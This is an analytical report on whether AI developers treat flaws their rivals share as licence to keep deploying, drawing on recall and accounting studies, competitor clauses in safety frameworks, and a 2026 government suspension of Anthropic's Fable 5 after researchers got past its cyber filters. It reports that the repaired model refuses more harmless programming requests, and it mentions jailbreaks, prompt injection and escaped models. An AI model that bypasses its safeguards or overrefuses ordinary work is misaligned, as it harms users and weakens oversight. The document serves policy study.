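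Kedia and colleagues discussed one possible source of error. The start date of an overstatement often comes from the company's own announcement, and a company might have started earlier than it admitted. If so, some of the apparent copycats had already begun overstating before their rival's restatement came out.

The re-examination turns what looked like the best corporate evidence for the license claim into evidence against it. Many companies apparently had the same fault, one of them admitted it, and the others improved. Investors may have contributed to the improvement. Lewis-Western and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Gleason, Jenkins and Johnson in which restatements lowered the share prices of other companies in the same industry that had restated nothing. Companies that come under suspicion from investors have a reason to fix their accounts before anyone looks into them.

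### Waiting for someone else to go first

Carmakers tend to announce recalls close together. *Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2022) analysed 3,117 US recalls from 1966 to 2013 with a statistical model for events that trigger others, and classed 73% of the recalls as belonging to clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 recalls after the first.

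The first carmaker to issue a recall in a cluster lost up to 67% more in the stock market than those that followed. Followers lost less the sooner they issued their own recalls. The first carmaker's loss was also larger when more time had passed since the last cluster.

These losses were modest and brief. From the day before an announcement to five days after it, the average share price fell by 0.89% for a first recall and 0.22% for a later one, before adjusting for differences between the recalls. For a carmaker worth $30 billion, about the average, the difference between those declines comes to $200 million. When the researchers followed share prices for 20 days after the announcement, they could no longer distinguish the difference from chance.

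The recalls in a cluster often have little to do with one another. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021) repeats the study's example from August 2017, when Ford recalled cars over leaky fuel tank valves. Within days, Honda announced a recall over a fuel tank, and Chrysler announced one over an oil hose. Of the 71 clusters that began with a brake recall, only 23 contained another brake recall. Later recalls cost less whether or not they concerned the same part as the first.

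The discount therefore doesn't require a shared flaw. It probably arose because a recall attracts less attention when another company's recall is already in the news, rather than because investors thought every manufacturer struggles with fuel valves. An AI developer could benefit in the same way by announcing a flaw in the same week that a rival announces a different one.

Which company issues the first recall also matters. According to Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, 31% of Toyota's recalls set off a cluster of recalls, compared with between 5% and 9% for every other carmaker. George Ball, one of the researchers, infers that companies are likely to hide behind a leader with a stellar reputation for quality. If AI developers behave the same way, an admission by the developer with the best reputation for safety would give the others the most cover.

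This discount gives a company a reason to wait before any rival has announced a recall, and a reason to hurry once one has. Suppose going first costs a carmaker $100 million and following costs $60 million, which matches the 67% gap. The carmaker knows of a defect and thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival will announce a recall within a month. If it announces now, it loses $100 million. If it waits a month and then announces, its expected loss is $80 million plus the cost of that month's accidents and lawsuits, so waiting is cheaper if those cost less than $20 million. Once a rival has announced, waiting only shrinks the discount, so the carmaker should announce at once.

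Companies delay being the first to admit a fault when they expect others to admit one too, and once one does, the rest follow sooner. The delay can be deadly. In a passage Roddel quotes, the study associates Toyota's unintended acceleration with 37 deaths and General Motors' faulty ignition switch with 124. Both carmakers hesitated after they knew of the defect. This clustering of admissions is one potential explanation for such delays, but the study doesn't show that it caused these two.

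When a fault is widespread, each company faces a lower penalty for it, which makes the fault easier to admit. The argument that shared knowledge of a flaw licenses continued deployment considers only the lower penalty. Easier admission helps drivers, because a carmaker that announces a recall must also offer a repair. An AI developer that admits to a flaw its rivals share makes no such commitment, so it can benefit from the lower penalty and leave the flaw in place.

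The US car safety regulator doesn't require carmakers to report when they first learned of a defect, so the researchers couldn't directly observe how long carmakers waited. They inferred the hiding from the clusters of recalls and the share prices. A rival's recall might also prompt a carmaker to inspect its own cars, which would produce clusters without any hiding, but this explains recalls of unrelated parts less well.

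Investors also seem to treat recalls very differently from restatements. *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, a study of 1,460 US recalls from 1990 to 2014, found that rivals' share prices rose briefly when a company announced a recall, whereas Gleason and colleagues found that they fell after a restatement. Perhaps investors see a defective part as one company's problem, which sends customers to its rivals, but see false accounts as a sign of what the rest of the industry has been doing. When a flaw turns up in one AI model, the other developers may gain or lose depending on whether the public sees it as more like a defective part or more like false accounts.

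### What separated repair from acceptance

These studies include cases where people behaved better after hearing about a common problem and cases where they behaved worse. Comparing these cases gives some idea of why, though no study follows a widespread fault from its discovery until an industry got rid of it.

The response to a widespread fault seems to depend largely on whether one person or company can fix it alone. A company that has overstated its profits can stop, and a carmaker can replace a valve, but a driver can't make the police honest by refusing to pay a bribe. In a thoroughly corrupt system, as Cheeseman and Peiffer explain, people who refuse to take part may pay more, wait longer or go without a service, and may feel that their refusal changes nothing. Learning that everyone else is paying bribes then makes it more reasonable to give in. For AI, this suggests that a shared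 flaw is more likely to become acceptable while nobody knows how to remove it, and that the first working fix would also change how other developers behave.

Punishment by outsiders probably matters too, though the evidence comes mainly from the study that Lewis-Western and colleagues dispute. If managers did copy their rivals, they did so when the rivals went unpunished. If they became more careful instead, investors' suspicion may have helped deter them where regulators did not. In either case, what happens to the first company caught matters. An AI developer that sees a rival release a faulty model without consequence may conclude that it would also go unpunished.

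A public record of who knew what, and when, would make delay harder to hide. The US Food and Drug Administration requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report the date they learned of a defect, so it can measure how long they took to act. Mukherjee and colleagues want the car regulator to require and publish the same date. They expect this to discourage carmakers from waiting for a rival to act first, but their study did not test it. The date would also distinguish an AI developer that reported a flaw within a week from one that had known about the same flaw for a year.

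A threat to a whole industry can give companies a reason to care about one another's faults. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, US reactor operators founded an institute to inspect their plants. An accident at one reactor can turn the public against all of them, so each operator had reason to care how the others ran theirs. Without inspections, a careless operator could have benefited from the others' efforts without doing its share.

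People also responded better to messages about harm to themselves or their area. The message that reduced bribery in Lagos was about the players' own taxes, and the one that encouraged reporting in Port Moresby was about the local area. AI customers may likewise press developers for longer about prompt injections, which can harm them directly, than about jailbreaks.

Of these conditions, only the messages were assigned at random. Companies that attracted an SEC investigation, for example, differed from those that did not, and those differences, rather than the investigation, may have discouraged others from copying them. The conditions are therefore plausible reasons why some faults get repaired, but the evidence doesn't show which matters most.

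### How close these cases are to AI

The bribery experiments are a poor guide to how AI developers behave. Each participant was one of thousands, and few people would have noticed what she did, whereas there are only a handful of AI developers and researchers test their models by name. The experiments are a better guide to the customers and voters who would have to put pressure on developers, since they are also numerous and each may feel that acting alone is pointless.

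Accounting is a closer parallel in one respect, because outsiders can't easily see inside a company's books or an AI model and so rely heavily on what the company admits. But a company that overstates its profits breaks an established rule and can stop whenever it chooses, while a developer may break no rule by releasing a model that attackers can jailbreak, and can't end jailbreaks by deciding to. Companies that cleaned up their accounts after a rival's restatement show that exposure can change conduct, but a technical weakness is harder to change.

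Carmakers resemble AI developers more than survey respondents do, because they are few and large, sell similar products to the public, and often discover faults after the sale. Their recalls are a reasonable guide to when a developer might admit to a flaw, but a worse guide to whether it would fix one. A mechanic can permanently replace a faulty valve, whereas a developer can block one jailbreak and still have a model that is open to others. The penalties that Mukherjee and colleagues measured were also losses in share price, so a developer whose shares don't trade publicly would have to be penalized in some other way, such as by losing customers or staff.

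Reactor operators had the strongest reason to help one another, but they also had less to lose by doing so. In 1979, US electricity companies usually had their own territories, so they did not lose customers by helping one another run reactors safely. AI developers compete for the same customers, and one that shares a fix with its rivals gives up an advantage it paid for. Developers do have a shared reason to prevent a disaster, since the public might blame all AI for one caused by a single model, much as it might blame all reactors for one accident. But this would lead them to share fixes only if they took the risk seriously beforehand and valued the protection more than the customers they could win by keeping a fix to themselves.

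## Do developers' own safety rules relax when rivals have the same flaw?

Several developers have included *competitor clauses* in their safety frameworks. These clauses allow a developer to lower its safeguards if a rival has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a framework. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) considered marginal risk relative to competitors' models, some only by implication. Companies in nuclear energy and transport also measure marginal risk, but rarely against a competitor. Williams and colleagues write that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator that it can cut safety measures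 because a competitor has caused more deaths.

The clauses concern weak safeguards, not flaws in general. A safeguard that attackers can easily jailbreak is weak, so if all developers share this flaw, each could have grounds to relax its own safety rules.

### The clauses as they stood in 2025

In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its safety restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and then only in consultation with governments. It introduced a broader clause in October 2024 and kept it in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would add little to the risk. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall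 risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government for regulation.

OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It covers cases where a rival releases a model with what OpenAI classes as High or Critical capability, but without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists four conditions for lowering OpenAI's own requirements in response: OpenAI would rigorously confirm that the situation had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In the framework, OpenAI also promises to share information supporting its claim that its safeguards are more protective.

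These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were, and they rule out simply matching the worst developer, but they don't specify how much more protective OpenAI has to be. FAR.AI's testers jailbroke Grok 4.5 for $58. If a model like that triggered the clause, safeguards that cost an attacker $100 to defeat would count as more protective, although OpenAI would still have to argue that the change added no meaningful risk. Attackers could also learn from the public announcement which rival's model to use.

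Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision that it may lower the recommended level of security against model theft if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security. It may have revised this wording since.

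Meta's February 2025 framework includes a comparison with other models in its risk threshold. A model counts as a critical risk only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". On a literal reading, two models that could each make the same attack possible would both fall below the threshold, because the attack could still happen with the other model. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

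According to the same brief, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let developers compare their models with openly available ones when deciding on security measures, but it is less clear whether they can do so for other safeguards.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have changed since

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if safety measures fell behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the main justification as a collective action problem: if Anthropic slowed down to add safeguards while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead.

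Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Its unconditional plans cover some of the most worrying jailbreaks. The company says it will maintain or improve its current protections against people with basic technical training who want help with chemical or biological weapons.

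The old permission to lower safeguards is gone. In its place are three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or would dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
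- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

When rivals share a flaw, are close behind and are just as unsafe, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too, but it has not committed to one. Because it has committed to matching better safeguards, however, one rival's repair puts pressure on Anthropic to follow, much as one lab's repair did in the three-lab example.

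The rewrite also makes reliance on marginal risk more visible. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports. If it decides the industry-wide risk is high but goes ahead partly because other developers' systems pose that risk anyway, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

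Anthropic writes that its previous policy aimed to keep absolute risk acceptable regardless of what other developers did. This overstates how much the policy changed, since the 2025 version already contained the competitor clause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider who pushed for the rewrite acknowledges that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones.

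OpenAI's position is less settled. In May 2026, it still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. No finished revision seems to have appeared by mid-November, so it is unknown whether the marginal-risk section will survive. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, OpenAI describes holding back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its own safety standards. If it keeps doing so, it is applying an absolute test.

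### When a rival's weakness really does make safeguards pointless

Competitor clauses have some justification. If a terrorist who wants help with a weapon knows of an equally capable model without safeguards and can easily switch to it, another developer's safeguards won't stop him. They still cost that developer money and get in the way of legitimate users. A careful developer that keeps them may also fall behind careless ones, and so lose some of its ability to do safety research and influence the industry.

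But when several developers reason this way, each can conclude that it adds little risk even when the total risk is very large. Imagine five developers whose models each have an independent 5% chance of causing the same catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 23%, and withdrawing one model lowers it by about 4 percentage points. If each model's chance is 50% instead, the total is about 97%, and withdrawing one lowers it by only about 3 points, even though each model is ten times as dangerous.

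When models share a flaw, their failures may not be independent. If any situation that leads one of the five models to disaster would do the same to the others, withdrawing a single model doesn't reduce the risk. Each developer can then truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though there is a 50% chance of catastrophe that withdrawing all five models would eliminate. The calculation is right for a developer that can't influence its rivals, but it is a poor basis for an industry's rules because it ignores the possibility that developers could agree to hold back together.

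Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would not have prevented his cancer, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every mine liable. An AI developer might be in an even worse position if it had recognised a risk, added a safeguard and then weakened it because of a competitor, since it would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm.

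### What a developer has to establish first

Even a developer that accepts the reasoning needs facts that are hard to get. Williams and colleagues divide the task into three steps:

1. Determine whether the rival's model has passed the relevant capability threshold.
2. Determine whether the rival has equivalent safeguards.
3. Determine that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

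A developer that overestimates a rival's capabilities will relax its safety rules without good reason. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model definitely required them. A rival's published results may exaggerate what its model can do or come from tests that aren't comparable.

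A developer can just as easily underestimate a rival's safeguards. Companies keep some of them secret, and outsiders who study a model's behaviour may miss measures taken before release. A rival may also get equal protection from a different technique. Tests like FAR.AI's help by comparing several developers on a common scale, but only for the attacks the testers tried. Competitive pressure can make these errors worse by biasing a company towards overrating its own safeguards and underrating its competitors', and both mistakes make relaxing its rules look safer.

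Total risk is the hardest thing to judge. The risk from deliberate misuse stays the same only if attackers know that the rival's model will help them, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. An attacker may never have heard of the riskier model and use the famous one instead, or may find an openly available model too difficult to run. Two models with different strengths may also help an attacker more than either would alone.

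Harms that nobody seeks out, such as bad medical advice, tend to grow with the number of users. Suppose one chatbot has 10 million users and no safeguard against such advice, and each year it harms 1 user in 100,000, or 100 people. An equally capable chatbot has 90 million users and a safeguard that keeps the rate to 1 in a million, so it harms 90 people a year. The first developer's lack of a safeguard does not protect the second developer's users, so if the second developer drops its own safeguard to match, its chatbot will harm 900 people a year and the total will rise from 190 to 1,000.

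Prompt injections, like bad medical advice, are no less harmful when rival models have the same flaw. An attacker who wants a particular bank's files has to attack the model that bank uses. But someone who wants help with a weapon can use whichever model is easiest to jailbreak. The marginal-risk argument is therefore most plausible for jailbreaks, which are also the flaw that customers have the least reason to pay developers to fix.

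The argument for relaxing safety rules when rivals have the same flaw is least plausible for loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's wishes. Williams and colleagues note that if one model carries a 1% chance of such an event, a second like it could double the probability. Models that escaped might also amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code.

### How small increases add up

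The result of a marginal-risk assessment depends on the baseline. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two kinds. A *pre-AI baseline* is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it changes whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. Alaga and Chen found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

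In a hypothetical example, the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 1 in 1,000 without AI. Developers take turns releasing models, and each release raises the chance by 20%. Their rules allow any release that raises the chance by no more than 25% above its level with existing models.

| Releases so far | Yearly chance of an attack, per 1,000 | Increase from the latest release | Increase over no AI |
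|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | n/a | n/a |
| 1 | 1.2 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 20% | 44% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 20% | 107% |
| 7 | 3.6 | 20% | 258% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 20% | 519% |

Every release passes the test, but after ten releases the attack is about six times as likely as it was without AI. Five developers that each released two models a year would reach ten releases in twelve months. A rule against more than doubling the pre-AI risk would block the fourth release.

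The post-AI rule also allows developers to raise the risk in small steps by an amount it would block in a single step. A developer can't release a model that raises the risk by 44%, but it can release two models in succession that each raise it by 20%, which together raise it by 44%.

Williams and colleagues call this slow accumulation a "boiling frog" dynamic, and note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had already warned of "risk creep". They also describe a faster route, in which one developer drops its safeguards and others may lower theirs at about the same time to avoid a competitive disadvantage, so the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone.

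A developer can keep its thresholds from drifting by fixing the date of the baseline, as Anthropic does for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic asks whether a model could replace scarce experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, where "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Under that reading, a rival's later release cannot bring Anthropic's model back below the threshold, but it could still influence what Anthropic does once the model has crossed it. Alaga and Chen want developers to state which baseline they use and to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

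### A severity scale with a moving baseline

The choice of baseline also affects whether a jailbreak counts as serious. In July 2026, after its model Claude Fable 5 was suspended, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Anthropic hopes developers and governments will use such a scale to discuss the risks in consistent terms.

The scale rates a jailbreak on four things:

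- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different tasks or targets it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

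Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software. It imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find the vulnerability in December 2021, when it assumes no other tool could. That jailbreak is rated more severe than one that gets a present-day model to do the same thing, which is rated level 0 because the vulnerability is now public and every scanner detects it.

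Level 0 is reasonable here because the attacker gains nothing and defenders have had years to protect themselves. But a baseline can also move because attackers have acquired better tools, and then a lower rating doesn't mean anyone is safer. Anthropic already takes rivals' models into account in the automated filters that screen Fable 5's cyber requests. It aims to block the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, but regards those they can find as low-risk. It argues that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds a vulnerability and reports it responsibly. That is plausible for vulnerabilities that defenders can fix quickly, but less so for others.

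If a rival's model counts as an existing tool even when an attacker would have to jailbreak it first, developers could excuse a flaw because their rivals share it. With five equally capable models, jailbreaking any one would add nothing to what attackers could get by jailbreaking the other four, so all five jailbreaks would score zero.

Other parts of the scale count against a shared flaw. A technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, so common knowledge of a jailbreak raises its rating as long as the capability gain is above zero. Assessors can also raise the total score but not lower it. They might raise it if no near-term mitigation exists because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that would take a long time to patch, which may be why many shared flaws persist. They might also raise it if a jailbreak produces an especially dangerous result, such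 as a new critical vulnerability in widely deployed software, or becomes materially worse in combination with other known weaknesses.

### Has anyone used a competitor clause?

No developer is publicly known to have lowered its safeguards under a rule that takes rivals into account. OpenAI's silence is some evidence that it hasn't, because it promised to acknowledge any such adjustment. Silence from a company with a threshold like Meta's is much weaker evidence, because the company has nothing to announce when a model falls below the threshold because a rival offers the same capability.

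In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, has not yet arisen. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that the company's August 2026 risk report discusses both absolute and marginal risk, but a company can assess marginal risk without relying on it to justify a release. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Much of the policy consists of additional duties, so this is not evidence that Anthropic relaxed anything.

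A developer can also relax its rules by rewriting them, without invoking a clause. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it gave up its pledge to pause. This is the clearest case so far of a developer loosening its rules with its rivals in mind, but it only partly supports the license claim. Anthropic's stated reason was that it would fall behind if it held back alone, not that its rivals' weak safeguards would make its own look acceptable.

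## What happened when one developer was stopped for a flaw its rivals shared?

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models over a jailbreak. Anthropic replied that rival models could do the same things and that no developer can prevent every jailbreak. The episode is a rare test of whether a developer can escape a penalty by pointing out that its rivals are no better.

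### From release to return

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find and fix software weaknesses. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with filters meant to block help with cyberattacks. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had helped test Fable and approved its release.

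Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past Fable's filters and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak on 11 June on a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but he stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers.

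The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* gives differing accounts of the conversation. A source at Anthropic says the company got 90 minutes and no details of the threat, while an official says the administration spent hours trying to persuade the company.

Early that evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls. Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, even one who was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

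On 26 June, Lutnick let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks after it became unavailable.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which the company published on 12 June, contains an argument that runs roughly as follows:

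1. The jailbreak revealed only minor, already known software vulnerabilities, which other public models can find without a jailbreak.
2. No developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak.
3. Recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.
4. A narrow jailbreak is therefore not a good enough reason to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people can use.

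Anthropic later published more support for the claim about other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

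Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Five of the eight models it names are its own, two are OpenAI's and one is Kimi, so the tests don't show whether models from Google or xAI could do the same.

Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. More than 100 of them signed an open letter describing Mythos-class models as "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to SC Media, the letter named GPT-5.5 and Kimi among the models with similar capabilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings.

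The rivals' flaw was slightly different. Fable was supposed to refuse to find these vulnerabilities, and Amazon's researchers got it to do what its competitors did already. If GPT-5.5 finds them without a jailbreak, no safeguard was stopping it. Under a purely relative penalty, Anthropic would have lost nothing, since Fable with a jailbreak was no worse in this respect than GPT-5.5 without one.

### Would equal treatment have saved Fable?

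The argument gives the government a reason to treat developers alike, but it could do that by restricting all of them. Someone who thinks every leading model is too dangerous to release could accept Anthropic's first three points and welcome the halt. To conclude that Fable should be left alone, Anthropic must also assume that stopping all new models would be worse than tolerating narrow jailbreaks. Most customers would probably agree, but Anthropic doesn't argue for this in its statement. It does say there that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process, so it wasn't claiming that developers should always be free to release.

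Whether the same standard would halt the industry depends on what the standard was. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer can currently meet that demand, so it would stop them all. David Sacks, a White House adviser, described a narrower demand. He said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix this particular jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*).

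A developer can meet the narrower demand if it has enough time. Suppose testers find one new jailbreak a month in every model, and each takes two weeks to fix. If developers must withdraw a model until each jailbreak is fixed, every model will be unavailable about half the time, but if they have 30 days to fix it first, no model will be unavailable. Anthropic's prediction is reasonable for a 90-minute deadline, which is close to a ban on jailbreaks, but much less convincing for a realistic one.

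The government also answered the charge of inconsistency. An official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same threat because they fell below the level Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. On this view, a jailbreak matters more when only the filters keep the public from using an unusually capable hacking tool.

Anthropic replied that the reported technique hadn't unlocked any of the capabilities that set Mythos apart. Both points could be right, since the vulnerabilities Amazon's researchers obtained may have been harmless while their success was still some evidence that others might get further. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a narrow jailbreak leads to a broad one. Anthropic said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. That makes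 the government's fear less plausible, though Anthropic expected somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

### Was the jailbreak the real reason?

The jailbreak is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It bypassed Fable's filters, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to begin with and was available only to trusted organisations.

Lutnick's letter gave the broader reason that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House hadn't raised this in its talks with the company about the jailbreak and the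 controls. No public evidence supports the suspicion.

Trust had been weakening before Fable came out. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users the government had already approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before the release. If access by foreign organisations was the main worry, showing that GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities was unlikely to resolve it.

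Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said that assessing models was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and that the order had not needed a review by other agencies (S&P Global, 2026). The government has not published the evaluation.

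Others suspected that politics played a part. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a decision Anthropic is challenging in court. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order. Dean Ball, who briefly worked for the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security.

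The way OpenAI was treated gave the suspicion some support. On 22 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). The scores weaken the claim that Mythos was uniquely capable, though they don't prove that the two models were equally dangerous, because reproducing known vulnerabilities is only one part of hacking.

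But later that week, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the government lifted the limits in early July, after CAISI had tested the models. The episode fits the official explanation that anything as capable as Mythos needs a review, and counts against the idea that the government was interested only in Anthropic.

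OpenAI agreed to a request before releasing GPT-5.6, while Anthropic received an order, backed by the threat of criminal penalties, three days after releasing Fable. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the Fable suspension, which may explain some of the difference. But Anthropic had also notified officials about Fable in advance. The public record doesn't show how much of the difference came from capability, cooperation or politics.

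### What the pressure changed

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

As a side effect, Fable now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the model was too restrictive when it first came out.

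The repair may have done little for security. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so unless it refuses, a user can get much the same answer from it. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak was harmless, the government made it fix something that hardly needed fixing, and its customers had requests refused as a result.

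Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. It began drafting the severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

No rival is publicly known to have changed an existing model in response. OpenAI delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6, which affected who could use it but not necessarily how it behaved. In the three-lab example, one lab's repair made the others look worse and pushed them to follow. The repair to Fable, however, made it more annoying to programmers without giving them much in return, so competitors had little reason to copy it and would have needed an order of their own to do so.

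### Did sharing the flaw help Anthropic?

When Lutnick acted against only one developer, security experts defended the company, and a bipartisan group of four House members wrote to him. In the letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), from the office of Rep. Liccardo, they asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard. A senator who targeted one company and spared the rest might expect the same awkward question.

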